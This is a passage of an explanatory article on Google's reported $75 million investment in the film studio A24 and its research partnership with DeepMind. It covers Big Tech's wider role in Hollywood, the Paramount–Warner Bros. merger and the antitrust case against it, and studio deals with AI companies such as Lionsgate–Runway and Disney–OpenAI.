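# Google's A24 deal and Big Tech's expanding role in Hollywood

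## What Google and A24 agreed in June 2026

A24 is an independent film and television company based in New York. On 22 June 2026, it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, to develop AI tools for filmmakers. Google also invested in the studio, reportedly about $75 million. Google already owned YouTube, but it had never taken a stake in a film studio before.

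Other members of Big Tech (the largest technology companies, here mainly Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta) were in the film business well before this deal. Amazon bought the studio MGM, and Apple made an agreement with A24 in 2018 for a series of films. Google made its deal while entertainment companies were suing AI developers over intellectual property and many people who work in film opposed the technology outright. As a result, a fairly small investment set off a large argument about whether Google helps or threatens Hollywood. Parts of that argument depend on the terms of the deal, only some of which are public.

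### The studio and the laboratory

Daniel Katz, David Fenkel and John Hodges founded A24 in August 2012. It began by acquiring films and distributing them to cinemas, with its first release in early 2013, and later made films as well. Its film *Moonlight* (2016) won the Academy Award for Best Picture, and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) won seven Oscars, including Best Picture. Its other films include *Lady Bird*, *Hereditary* and *Uncut Gems*, and its television series include *Euphoria* and *Beef*. The company handles 18 to 20 films a year, many by directors with a strong personal style.

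Unusually for a studio, A24 has fans of its own, as distinct from fans of its films. Cabili (2026), in *Google is investing $75 million in A24*, cites a survey by the research firm NRG in which more than half of all moviegoers counted themselves as fans. (A24 supplied the figures, so they deserve a small discount.)

A24's biggest hit, *Backrooms*, opened in May 2026, just before the deal. The horror film, which the director Kane Parsons adapted from a YouTube series of the same name, went on to take about $400 million worldwide, roughly twice as much as the studio's next most successful film, *Marty Supreme*. According to Cabili, DeepMind and A24 were already talking before Scott Belsky joined the studio from the software company Adobe in January 2025. That was some sixteen months before *Backrooms* opened, so Google's investment doesn't appear to have been a response to the film's success.

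The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* also lists the film *Obsession* among A24's recent hits, apparently by mistake. *Obsession* is not among A24's ten highest-grossing films. The confusion likely comes from its director, Curry Barker, who has since signed up to make a new version of *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre* with A24.

Belsky, a partner in A24 but not a founder, leads A24 Labs, the studio's technology division of about 20 people. He thinks AI developers alienated filmmakers by selling the technology as a way to make films cheaper and faster, according to TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood* (2026). A24 Labs is supposed to look for uses of AI that leave creative control with the filmmaker and make it easier to take risks.

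The other partner, DeepMind, is a much larger research organisation. The Ankler describes it as the laboratory behind Gemini, Veo and AlphaFold. Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Veo, the one that worries Hollywood, is a generative video model, an AI system that produces moving images from text, pictures or other video. Models of this kind learn from training data made up of very large amounts of existing video with text describing it. A studio's library, the finished films and series whose rights it holds, is therefore valuable to an AI developer, apart from what it earns from viewers.

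### The terms, and who has confirmed them

Google and A24 have not published the contract. On the day of the announcement, Google published a short post, which Screen Daily attributes to Eli Collins, a vice president of product at DeepMind. Most of the specific terms come from other sources, mainly a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same day, which Cabili summarises. *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24* (Rooprai and Chmielewski, 2026), a Reuters report, drew on its own unnamed source, and *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026), in the trade publication TheWrap, apparently did too. Four days after the announcement, the A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin gave a statement to *Wired*, and *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash* (Gonzalez, 2026) reprinted much of it.

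| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Google has invested in A24 | Google's post |
| The sum is about $75 million | Unnamed sources, in the *Journal* and in Knapp |
| The agreement runs for several years | The *Journal*, via Cabili; no length in Google's post |
| The agreement is non-exclusive | The *Journal*, via Cabili; not in Google's post |
| Google gets no access to A24's library or other content data | The *Journal*, via Cabili; not in Google's post |
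| It is not a data-training deal | An unnamed source, in Rooprai and Chmielewski |
| DeepMind's researchers work beside A24's staff | Google's post; Shin, in Gonzalez |
| Filmmakers keep full creative control | An unnamed source, in Rooprai and Chmielewski |
| A storyboard tool is an early project | The *Journal*, via Cabili |

The $75 million figure is probably right, but neither company has confirmed it. Rooprai and Chmielewski note that DeepMind did not comment on the value of the investment. Screen Daily got no comment from A24 on the deal or the amount.

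Knapp also writes that the money is "tied to their AI deal and not a capital raise". In a capital raise, a company normally sells shares to fund its business in general. Google may have bought shares as part of a package with the research agreement, instead of as one of several investors in a funding round. Or the money may be mostly a research budget with some shares attached. Google's own phrase, "an investment in A24", favours the first reading, and both Knapp and Cabili describe a stake. But Knapp's article also says the investment pays for research into filmmaking tools, which favours the second. The answer determines whether Google is helping to pay for A24's films or for software.

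The agreement is non-exclusive, which The Next Web presents as a protection for A24 because the studio is not locked into Google's tools. Non-exclusivity normally leaves both parties free to work with others, so unless the contract restricts it further, DeepMind can also sign similar agreements with other studios and use what it learned at A24.

The reported exclusion of A24's library answers the obvious suspicion that Google was buying films to train Veo. Google oddly left the exclusion out of its post, but it is still credible because the *Journal*'s account and the Reuters source both support it, and A24 would have every reason to insist on it. The Next Web concludes that Google cannot train models on A24's catalogue. That goes further than the reported term, because a contract can withhold the library from Google without covering copies of A24's films that Google might find elsewhere.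 The reports also leave unclear what happens to new material that A24's staff create while working with DeepMind.

The accounts differ on creative control. Rooprai and Chmielewski report that filmmakers keep full creative control, which would be an assurance to directors about their films. Screen Daily reports that A24 keeps full creative control "of its own growth", which would be an assurance about the company's independence. Both accounts may come from one source that one of the reporters paraphrased loosely. No named person has given either assurance in those terms.

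The joint work is better documented, because people at both companies have described it on the record. Collins wrote that researchers and A24 would "test, iterate and build" side by side, and that DeepMind would get feedback and guidance from leading artists. Shin described it similarly. Unnamed sources in both the Reuters and Screen Daily reports said that A24 gets access to DeepMind's research, infrastructure and global reach in return. "Infrastructure" presumably means computing power, which a team of 20 would struggle to pay for at DeepMind's usual scale.

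The one concrete example of what Google and A24 will build is an AI tool for making storyboards, the sequences of drawings a director uses to plan a scene shot by shot before filming. Belsky told the *Journal* that the new tools would look nothing like "the prompted generation type of AI", meaning systems that turn a typed description into a finished picture or clip. The storyboard tool is reportedly an A24 Labs project, but it is unclear whether it runs on DeepMind's models or whether A24 Labs started on it before the partnership, so it is weak evidence of what the partnership will produce.

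In a social media post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, Belsky wrote that the new workflows "are TBD". Collins posted, more formally, that the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time". The two companies seem to have agreed to work together before settling on a product, or at least on one they were willing to name.

Hardly anyone has discussed the plan's distribution side. Cabili, Knapp and Gonzalez all describe tools for distribution as well as filmmaking, and Screen Daily's account mentions getting stories to audiences, but Google's post has nothing specific about it. Distribution could mean choosing release dates and cinemas, making trailers, dubbing or finding likely ticket buyers. Finding ticket buyers would suit Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, but that is a guess.

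### How much money it is

All the accounts point to a minority stake, a share of a company too small to control it. The last known price for A24 dates from 2024, when the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led a funding round that valued the studio at $3.5 billion. Thrive put in about as much as Google did. At that valuation the arithmetic is

$$\frac{\$75\text{ million}}{\$3{,}500\text{ million}} \approx 2.1\%.$$

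At A24's 2024 valuation of $3.5 billion, Google's $75 million would buy about 2.1% of the company, whether or not the investment is added to that valuation. This is only an illustration, because the companies have disclosed neither the valuation Google accepted nor the size of its stake, and the 2024 figure may be out of date. TechRepublic reports that A24's revenue more than doubled in the two years before the deal, and *Backrooms* has probably helped. If Google's investment valued A24 at $7 billion, the $75 million bought about 1.1%.

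Earlier investors bought a larger stake. The film-studies blog Observations on film art (2024) records a previous investment of $225 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, or 9% if the valuation included the new money. When A24 explored a sale in 2021, at an asking price of up to $3 billion, Quartz described Fenkel and Katz as its majority owners. Their present share is not public. With one or two per cent, Google could not outvote the major shareholders, so any influence it has over A24 would have to come from special rights in the contract or from A24's wish to keep a rich and useful partner.

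The sum is substantial for A24. It would have covered the $70 million cost of *Marty Supreme*, with a little left over, and would cover about 43% of the $175 million film of the video game *Elden Ring*. Alex Garland is directing that film, which is A24's most expensive production so far.

For Google it is tiny. In July 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). (The Next Web's figure of $175 billion to $185 billion is out of date.) Against the midpoint of $200 billion, the A24 investment comes to

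$$\frac{\$0.075\text{ billion}}{\$200\text{ billion}} = 0.0375\%,$$

or a little over three hours of spending at the year's average rate. The comparison is a bit unfair, since capital spending goes on servers, data centres and networking equipment, and a stake in a film studio is a different sort of purchase. Google's commitment to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, is closer in kind. Cabili puts that at up to $40 billion, more than 500 times what Google reportedly paid for its share of A24. So the price is poor evidence of a grand plan for Hollywood. Google could afford this as an experiment and write it off without its shareholders noticing.

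### What the companies have not published

The largest gap in what Google and A24 have disclosed is whether the deal gives Google any governance rights, such as a board seat, access to internal accounts, a veto over certain decisions or a chance to match any offer for A24. An investor with two per cent may have no say at all, or it may have negotiated rights like these, which can matter far more than the percentage.

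Google and A24 also have not disclosed who will own the tools. If A24 Labs and DeepMind build a storyboard application together, Google might be free to sell it to every other studio, A24 might keep it to itself for a few years, or each might own the parts it wrote. Keeping the application to itself would best serve A24's commercial interest, but letting Google sell it widely fits best with A24's claim that it is shaping tools on behalf of artists in general.

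People also leave records of their choices when they use such software. If a director asks for ten versions of a shot and keeps one, the record of that choice contains information about the director's taste. Whether the reported ban on Google's use of A24's "content data" covers such records depends on how the contract defines the phrase.

The two companies have also given no milestones, no end date and no list of the films or directors involved. It is not known whether a director making a film with A24 can opt out of the tools entirely. The assurance about creative control suggests so, but it came from an unnamed source, without details.

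### News since the announcement

Many of A24's fans reacted angrily, and the studio replied with Shin's statement of 26 June. "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines," Shin said, adding that A24 entered the partnership because it wants to "dictate" what tools get built for artists. Collins's post describes a more modest role, in which the studio and its filmmakers "can help shape" new technology and DeepMind receives their feedback. Google's wording seems more reliable. With about 20 people in A24 Labs and Google owning perhaps two per cent of A24, it is hard to see what would let the studio dictate anything to DeepMind, unless the contract gives it powers that neither side has mentioned.

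Shin's statement also seems to be either company's last public comment on the partnership. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a released tool, a film made with one, or any further terms. Five months is a short time in a research programme meant to last for years, so the silence is weak evidence of trouble.

In September A24 joined the bidding for Letterboxd, a website where people log and review films, and by November there were rumours that A24 itself might be sold. If it were, the unpublished terms of its deal with Google would determine whether Google has any say over the buyer and whether the research agreement continues under the new owner.

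## Technology companies as owners, financiers and distributors of film

Technology companies became powerful in film and television well before studios began arguing about AI tools. Amazon bought a studio, Apple and Netflix pay for films and series for their streaming services, and Google owns YouTube, which has the largest audience on American television. These businesses differ in who loses money if a film fails, who owns it if it succeeds, and whether the company needs films to make a profit.

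Netflix is hard to classify. It developed in Silicon Valley and investors long grouped it with the technology giants, but nearly all its income comes from entertainment. Amazon, Apple and Google would each still be among the largest companies in the world if they closed their film and television operations.

### Amazon and the purchase of MGM

Amazon completed its purchase of MGM, the studio behind the James Bond and Rocky films, in March 2022 for $8.45 billion. It got a working studio and a library of more than 4,000 films and 17,000 television episodes, but not control of Bond, MGM's most valuable property. The producers Barbara Broccoli and Michael G. Wilson held that control by contract and did not agree to hand it over until February 2025.

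When Amazon MGM makes a film for cinemas, Amazon pays for the production and marketing and normally owns the result. Cinemas keep very roughly half of ticket sales, and Amazon, as distributor, gets the rest. Any studio works this way, but Amazon's model differs once the film moves to Prime Video, its streaming service. Most people who watch it there pay nothing extra, because Prime Video comes with the Prime membership that also gives them free delivery. Amazon earns its money back through membership fees, the advertisements it has shown on Prime Video since early 2024, and whatever else members buy.

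Amazon's 2024 Christmas action film *Red One* shows how hard it is to tell whether a technology company's film made money. It reportedly cost $250 million and took about $186 million in cinemas, which would be a large loss for an ordinary studio. Amazon then announced that 50 million people had watched it in its first four days on Prime Video, but nobody outside the company can say how much those viewers were worth. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2016 that awards for its productions also help its retail business: "When we win a Golden Globe, it helps us sell more shoes."

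Amazon spent $18.9 billion on video and music in 2023, according to its annual report. That figure includes songs and live sport, so films account for only part of it, but few traditional studios could match even that part. Amazon has also started to produce hits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Department of Justice Antitrust Division*, from June 2026, lists Amazon MGM's *Project Hail Mary* among recent box-office successes from companies outside the old group of major studios. As an owner, Amazon can also drop films, as it did with *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about OpenAI.

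### Apple and Netflix as commissioners

Apple pays film-makers and production companies for films and series, which it shows on its streaming service, Apple TV. It has never bought a major studio. One of its early deals, signed with A24 in 2018, led to *On the Rocks* and *The Tragedy of Macbeth*. When Apple wants a film in cinemas, it hires a traditional distributor for a fee and keeps most of the risk.

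The results have varied widely. Apple reportedly paid $200 million for the spy comedy *Argylle*, which grossed about $96 million after Universal released it in 2024. A year later, Warner Bros. released Apple's *F1*, which grossed about $630 million and was Apple's first real hit in cinemas.

The Information reported in March 2025 that Apple's streaming service was losing more than $1 billion a year, with about 45 million subscribers and roughly $4.5 billion of annual spending on programmes. Apple can afford the reported loss, which is less than 1% of the roughly $109 billion in sales that the division containing the service made in the 2025 financial year. That division also includes the App Store and cloud storage. The streaming service gives people another reason to stay with Apple's devices and brings the company some prestige. It also helps Apple enter other businesses. A few months after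 the film *F1* came out, Apple bought the US television rights to Formula 1.

Netflix has no such cushion. According to Bloomberg's *Paramount Beats Netflix in Months-Long Fight for Warner Bros* (2026), the company has more than 325 million paying customers and planned to spend about $20 billion on films, series and other entertainment in 2026. That is

$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{325\text{ million}} \approx \$62$$

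per customer per year. A service with a tenth as many customers would have to spend over $600 on each of them to offer as much, which nobody could charge. This is most of the case for scale in streaming, and it explains a good deal of what happened to Warner Bros. Discovery.

Netflix licenses some finished films and makes others itself. When it commissions one from an outside producer, it typically pays the whole cost plus a fee and keeps the worldwide rights. The producer can't lose money, but earns little or nothing extra if the film is a hit. For example, Sony's animation studio made *KPop Demon Hunters* (2025) for Netflix and reportedly earned a fee of about $20 million. The film became the most-watched in Netflix's history, and most of the benefit went to Netflix.

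Netflix doesn't sell phones or groceries, so its films and series bring it little benefit outside entertainment. It has a growing advertising business and has bought InterPositive, which makes AI tools for film production. But Netflix is more like Paramount than Apple in that it has no other major business to support it if its films and series stop attracting subscribers.

### YouTube and the television set

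YouTube mostly avoids paying for programmes in advance. Creators cover their own costs and keep the copyright, so they bear the loss if a video fails. YouTube sells advertising around their videos and, on ordinary long videos, gives the creator 55% of that revenue. Alphabet said YouTube's revenue from advertising and subscriptions passed $60 billion in 2025.

Google once tried commissioning series through YouTube Originals, which began in the mid-2010s and was meant to attract subscribers. The best known was *Cobra Kai*, a sequel to the *Karate Kid* films. Google lost interest and wound down most of the programme in 2022. By then *Cobra Kai* had moved to Netflix, where it became much more successful. Google seems to have concluded that it was better at finding an audience for other people's work than at choosing what to make, and it has had little reason to reconsider, given the viewing figures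 since then.

According to the audience-measurement company Nielsen, YouTube accounted for 15.8% of the time Americans spent watching television in August 2026, compared with 7.7% for Netflix, 4.8% for Disney's streaming services and 4.2% for Prime Video (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). Prime Video's best month was May, when live sport and *The Boys* helped it reach 4.5% (Nielsen, 2026). The August ranking doesn't list Apple's service separately, so it must be part of the 7.1% for "other streaming".

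Total viewing fell by 4.4% in August, after the World Cup ended, and streaming as a whole gained share because its viewing fell more slowly than the total. YouTube's viewing grew by 6%, and by 9% among adults over 50. The longer trend is safer to rely on than one month. YouTube's share was 7.9% in November 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Media Distributor Gauge*) and had already reached 14.2% by July (Nielsen, 2026, *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming*).

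Nielsen's method understates YouTube's audience in some ways. It counts only viewing on television sets, which excludes the large amount of YouTube watched on phones and laptops. It also excludes YouTube TV, Google's paid bundle of live channels. If someone watches a match on ESPN through YouTube TV, Nielsen credits the time to Disney, which owns ESPN. However, the 15.8% covers everything on YouTube, including podcasts, music, cartoons for toddlers and repair videos. It measures YouTube's share of television viewing and is a poor guide to how many films people watch there.

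Google has begun to buy rights to programmes that used to go to broadcasters. It has sold access to the NFL's Sunday football games since 2023. In December 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences sold Google's YouTube the exclusive worldwide rights to the Oscars ceremony from 2029 to 2033. Disney's ABC network keeps the US broadcast until the hundredth ceremony in 2028. YouTube will show the ceremony free, and Google will help the Academy digitise parts of its film collection.

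The Oscars deal made the Academy dependent on Google for its main source of income, at a time when Google had no share in any film studio. The deal gives Google a famous live event to sell advertising around and a central position in film culture that YouTube Originals never came close to winning. It gives Google no rights in the nominated films and no vote on who wins.

### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

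Skydance Media, a production company run by David Ellison, took over Paramount in August 2025 for $8 billion. A month later the merged company, Paramount Skydance, made a private offer for Warner Bros. Discovery. Warner owned one of Hollywood's oldest studios, the streaming service HBO Max, and cable channels including CNN.

Warner invited other offers and in December agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix for $27.75 a share, or $82.7 billion including debt. Paramount responded with a hostile bid, appealing directly to Warner's shareholders instead of its board. It kept improving the terms until February 2026, when it offered $31 a share for the whole company and agreed to pay the $2.8 billion that Warner would owe Netflix for backing out. Netflix declined to match the offer, and Paramount and Warner signed their agreement on 27 February.

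Netflix's $82.7 billion bid for Warner and Paramount's bid of about $110 billion are not directly comparable because they covered different assets. Under the Netflix deal, Warner's shareholders would have kept the cable channels as a separate company. Paramount offered $3.25 more a share, so, leaving aside risk and timing, its offer was better only if the cable business was worth less than that. Netflix's investors seemed relieved that the company was out of the bidding. Its shares rose 8.8% in early trading the next morning, Bloomberg reported.

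*Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) puts the final price at $81 billion for the shares and nearly $111 billion including Warner's debts. In April, thousands of actors, writers and directors, including Denis Villeneuve and J.J. Abrams, signed an open letter against the merger, warning of fewer jobs and less choice for audiences. Others, including James Cameron, supported Ellison.

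The US Justice Department closed its inquiry into the merger of Paramount and Warner on 12 June, concluding that the deal was unlikely to harm competition. It reasoned that both companies were smaller in streaming than the three largest services, so combining them might produce a stronger rival. In cinemas, it cited Amazon MGM, the growing interest of Netflix and Apple, and A24's *Backrooms* and forthcoming *Elden Ring* as evidence that newer companies could compete. Google invested in A24 ten days after the inquiry closed.

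State governments disagreed with the Justice Department. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the states' trust in the department's antitrust work "has been destroyed", according to Bloomberg's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’*. On 13 July, Bonta and the attorneys general of 11 other states sued to stop the merger. The states calculated that Paramount and Warner together would distribute about 27% of films in wide release, and that the merged company, Disney, Universal and Sony would together control 86%, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026).

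Four traditional distributors account for 86% of wide releases, so Amazon MGM, Apple, Netflix, Lionsgate, A24 and everyone else share the remaining 14%. Despite their money, technology companies are still minor players in cinemas, and their strength is in home viewing.

A federal court temporarily halted the merger on 20 July. On 24 July the companies agreed not to complete it before June 2027 unless the court ruled sooner, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026). The states and the companies settled on 21 September.

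Under the settlement described in *Paramount Execs Settle with AG Bonta Over Warner Acquisition* (2026), the merged company must produce 30 films a year for two years and 32 a year for the next three. It must also spend $300 million a year for five years on increasing film production in the United States, and guarantee independent editorial boards for CBS News and CNN. The promise on film numbers is less impressive than it sounds, because Paramount had already offered 30 cinema films a year in February, according to Engadget's *Paramount agrees to buy Warner Bros. Discovery*. The states' lawsuit added two films a year from the third year on. It also turned a promise made during a takeover into a legal obligation, which is worth more.

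The merger closed on 6 October 2026. The combined company is now called Skydance, and Ellison runs it with Ynon Kreiz, who, as noted in CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (2026), previously ran the toy company Mattel. (CBS News belongs to Skydance, so it was reporting on its own new owner.)

### The Ellison fortune and Oracle

David Ellison's father is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle and one of the richest people in the world. Paramount could hardly have won without him. A trust he created guaranteed $45.7 billion for the Warner bid, which reassured Warner's board that the cash would arrive even if other investors withdrew. Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Apollo committed another $57.5 billion in loans. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provided billions more. Paramount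 expected their funds to end up with nearly half of the company's equity, without voting rights.

Skydance has Larry Ellison's backing, but it isn't a Big Tech studio, because Oracle didn't buy Warner. Ellison's money came from technology roughly as an earlier generation of studio owners' money came from oil or drinks, and Skydance still has to live on films, television and advertising. Amazon can treat a film that loses money as a cost of keeping Prime members happy, whereas Skydance has no comparable business to support and has to pay its lenders. If it borrowed the full $57.5 billion at 7%, a rate chosen only for illustration, the interest would be about $4 billion a year, several times what Apple was reportedly losing on its entire streaming service.

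The family connection could still matter because Oracle sells computing power to AI developers. An owner with a fortune in Oracle shares may have views about which AI tools a studio should adopt or whose computers should run them, so a deal between Skydance and Oracle would deserve a close look. But this influence would depend on one family's wishes and might not survive a sale or a quarrel. Amazon's interest in MGM is part of how the company makes money and doesn't depend on who is in charge.

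### Did YouTube push the studios together?

A popular explanation for the studio mergers is competition from YouTube. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument when Netflix first agreed to buy Warner. Netflix already dominated paid streaming and didn't obviously need a century-old studio, but Thompson says in *This Week in Stratechery* (Thompson and Sharp) that the biggest reason for the purchase was "the specter of Google, in this case YouTube". If free videos take up more of people's evenings, a paid service needs franchises that individual YouTube creators can't offer, such as Batman and Harry Potter.

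The timing gives this some support. YouTube's share of television viewing rose from about 10.8% in November 2024 to 12.9% in November 2025, just before Netflix made its agreement, though Nielsen changed part of its method in between, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Netflix had more cause to worry over the following months. TheWrap's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Hold Steady as Top 3 Most-Watched for August* gives YouTube 13.1% and Netflix 8.7% in August 2025. A year later, YouTube was up 2.7 points and Netflix was down one. Shares alone can't show that the same people switched from one to the other.

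The argument runs into trouble when one asks what a merger would do about it. Adding up the shares gives a rough idea:

| Combination | Combined share of US television viewing | YouTube in the same month |
|---|---|---|
| Paramount and Warner, all channels and services, July 2025 | 7.0% + 6.0% = 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Paramount and Warner, streaming only, August 2026 | 2.3% + 1.4% = 3.7% | 15.8% |
| Netflix and Warner's streaming services, August 2026 | 7.7% + 1.4% = 9.1% | 15.8% |

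The July 2025 figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube’s TV Viewership Streak Continues for 6th Consecutive Month* (2025) and the others from Rijo. With every channel included, Paramount and Warner together almost matched YouTube in July 2025, but much of that viewing was on cable and broadcast television, which are losing viewers. In streaming, which is growing, the two together would still have trailed Disney and Prime Video in August 2026, with less than a quarter of YouTube's share. Warner's streaming services account for about 1.5% of American viewing, and Netflix offered $82.7 billion for the business that includes them.

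That somewhat understates Warner's audience, because people also watch its films and series on other companies' services. Netflix may also have hoped that Warner's characters would be worth far more if it could show them to its 325 million customers. Still, if the aim was to catch YouTube in hours watched, buying Warner was a very expensive way to narrow the gap only slightly. The cost of programmes per subscriber explains the bids better, at least for Paramount. Its streaming service was too small to spend like Netflix, and Paramount could no longer rely on its cable channels to make up the difference.

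Paramount's stated reason for merging with Warner Bros. Discovery fits this. Its chief legal officer, Makan Delrahim, wrote of the need "to compete more effectively with Netflix, and other leading services" in a letter quoted in TheWrap's *Paramount Urges California AG to Support Warner Bros. Discovery Merger*. Those other services may include YouTube, but Delrahim named Netflix first.

Companies that want to merge have a motive for talking about YouTube, because a merged company looks smaller when regulators define the market more broadly. In December 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive Greg Peters told investors that adding Warner would take Netflix from about 8% of US viewing to 9%, still well behind YouTube. Fox made a similar comparison when it agreed to buy Roku, which makes streaming devices and software, for about $22 billion. According to Rijo, Fox's presentation to investors used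 Nielsen's figures to rank the combined company third, behind YouTube and Disney.

The Justice Department approved the Paramount merger without accepting this broad definition. It found that YouTube and TikTok compete with streaming services for people's attention but aren't substitutes for them under antitrust law. Roughly, this means too few people would switch from HBO Max to YouTube if HBO Max raised its price a little. That seems right, and it is compatible with a weaker version of Thompson's argument. YouTube makes it harder for every paid service to grow, and services that can't grow on their own look for companies to buy. Competition from YouTube was probably one of several pressures on Netflix and a less direct one on Paramount, whose cable channels would have declined anyway.

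### What is new about Google's stake in A24

Google could stay out of the contest for Warner because YouTube doesn't need to own films. While *Backrooms* was a YouTube series, for example, Google could sell advertising around it at little cost. But A24 then paid for the film and took the risk, and Google had no share in the studio when the film became a hit.

With its June 2026 investment in A24, Google, the company with the largest audience on American television, owns part of a film studio for the first time. The stake is small and reportedly gives Google neither control over what A24 makes nor films to show. Amazon paid more than a hundred times as much for MGM and could then decide what the studio made, while Apple got films to show as A24's customer.

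Google has shown no sign of returning to the commissioning it gave up in 2022. No public information connects the deal to YouTube, although the partners' vague plans for distribution tools leave that possibility open. Google has bought a working relationship with filmmakers, which it never needed to run YouTube.

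## AI deals between studios and technology companies

Studios and technology companies have made several AI agreements since 2024, and Google's partnership with A24 looks unusual among them. Most of the studios supplied films or characters. Netflix bought an AI company, and Amazon built its own tools. Google is paying A24 and reportedly getting no films or characters in return.

A studio can license its intellectual property (IP), mainly its rights in films and characters, to an AI company in very different ways. A training licence lets the developer train a model on the studio's films, so that the model learns how they look and move. If the developer then sells that model to everyone, rival studios benefit too, so some studios ask for a private version instead. A character licence covers the model's output, for example by letting people make clips of Mickey Mouse with Disney's permission.

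| Date | Parties | Sum | What the AI company receives | What the studio receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, extended June 2026 | Lionsgate and Runway | Not public | Library footage to customise a model; franchises for short series | A private video model; later, shares in Runway | Active, no series released yet |
| December 2025 | Disney and OpenAI | $1 billion planned, reportedly none paid | Would have been Disney's money and more than 200 characters | Would have been OpenAI shares and fan-made clips for Disney+ | Dead since March 2026 |
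| March 2026 | Netflix and InterPositive | $587 million | Cash for its owners | The whole company, with its tools and staff | Complete |
| 2026 | Amazon MGM and Amazon's cloud division | Internal; grants to filmmakers not public | MGM's IP to train models on | A production platform | In use, no release date for its first series |
| June 2026 | A24 and Google DeepMind | About $75 million | A small stake and filmmakers' feedback | Money, research help and computing power | Active, no tool released yet |
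| November 2026 | Disney and Adobe | Not public | Disney's IP to customise models, and publicity | Private models and engineering help | Active, film work at an early stage |

These sums are not directly comparable, because Netflix paid $587 million for a whole company, Google paid $75 million for a small stake in another, and Disney never made its planned $1 billion investment.

### Lionsgate and Runway

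In September 2024, Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, made an agreement with Runway, a New York start-up that develops generative video models. TV Technology's *Lionsgate Says It is Working with Runway Partners* reports that Runway would build a model customised to Lionsgate's films and television, exclusively for the studio and the filmmakers who work with it.

*Hollywood Embraces Video Generation* describes the method as fine-tuning. Runway starts with a general model that has learned from a huge amount of video how people walk and how light falls on a face, then trains it further on a much smaller set of Lionsgate material so that its output looks more like those films. The studio planned to use the model for storyboards, rough moving previews of scenes and some post-production, and possibly to rework finished films for other genres or age ratings, according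 to Netflix Junkie's *Lionsgate and Runway AI Forge New Partnership for AI-Powered Content Creation*. Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice-chairman, talked in 2025 about turning an action film into a milder anime version in about three hours.

TheWrap reported later that year that the project had run into trouble. An unnamed person told it that Lionsgate's library was too small to create a model, and that even Disney's would be. Lionsgate replied that the work was going to plan. Fine-tuning needs far less footage than building a model from scratch, so the complaint was presumably about the more ambitious uses, such as generating whole films.

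A rough calculation shows why a library might fall short. Particle.news' *Lionsgate Takes Stake in Runway to Co-Develop AI-Generated Content* (2026) puts Lionsgate's at more than 20,000 titles. If they average 90 minutes, which is a guess, that comes to

$$20{,}000 \times 1.5\text{ hours} = 30{,}000\text{ hours}.$$

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Google's long-standing figure. At that rate, YouTube receives about as much video in an hour as Lionsgate has in its entire library, assuming 90 minutes per title. Lionsgate's footage has much higher production quality, and a television series runs far longer than 90 minutes. But even if the library is ten times larger than estimated, YouTube would receive that much video in less than half a day.

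The other difficulty was that owning the copyright in *John Wick* does not by itself give Lionsgate the legal right to generate new footage using Keanu Reeves's likeness (his recognisable face, body or voice). Most contracts for older films were written before anyone considered this use, so it is unclear who would have to agree and who would get paid.

A private model also builds on the data the developer used to train its general model, and Lionsgate's consent covers only the data Lionsgate supplied. Fortune (2024) noted that artists were already suing Runway for copyright infringement when Lionsgate signed, and that the news site 404 Media had accused Runway of training on popular YouTube videos without permission. Fortune also listed Google, which owns YouTube, among Runway's investors.

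On 11 June 2026, eleven days before the A24 announcement, Lionsgate and Runway extended their partnership. Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, and the two will develop new films and series together, according to Runway (2026). The first releases are supposed to be AI-generated short series based on existing Lionsgate properties, though TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* notes that the companies didn't name any.

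Particle.news calls the stake "non-cash", which probably means Lionsgate got its shares in return for rights or services. Runway is valued at about $5.3 billion, so even a small holding could be worth more than the short series. Lionsgate now owns part of its AI supplier, the reverse of A24's arrangement, in which the AI partner owns part of the studio. More than two years after their first, widely publicized agreement, Lionsgate and Runway don't appear to have released a film or series from it.

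### Disney, OpenAI and the end of Sora

Disney was slow to make AI licensing deals. In May 2024, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were offering studios millions of dollars for AI partnerships, but Disney and Netflix weren't willing to license their content, according to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024). Warner Bros. Discovery would consider licensing only some of its programmes. Steinberg (2025) writes in *OpenAI can’t afford to ignore Hollywood’s warning* that OpenAI executives visited Los Angeles in February 2025 and left without a deal.

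Disney appeared to change its mind in December 2025, when it announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, covering OpenAI's video app, Sora. Users would be able to make clips of up to 30 seconds with more than 200 Disney characters, including Cinderella and Darth Vader, and Disney would show a selection on its streaming service, Disney+. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

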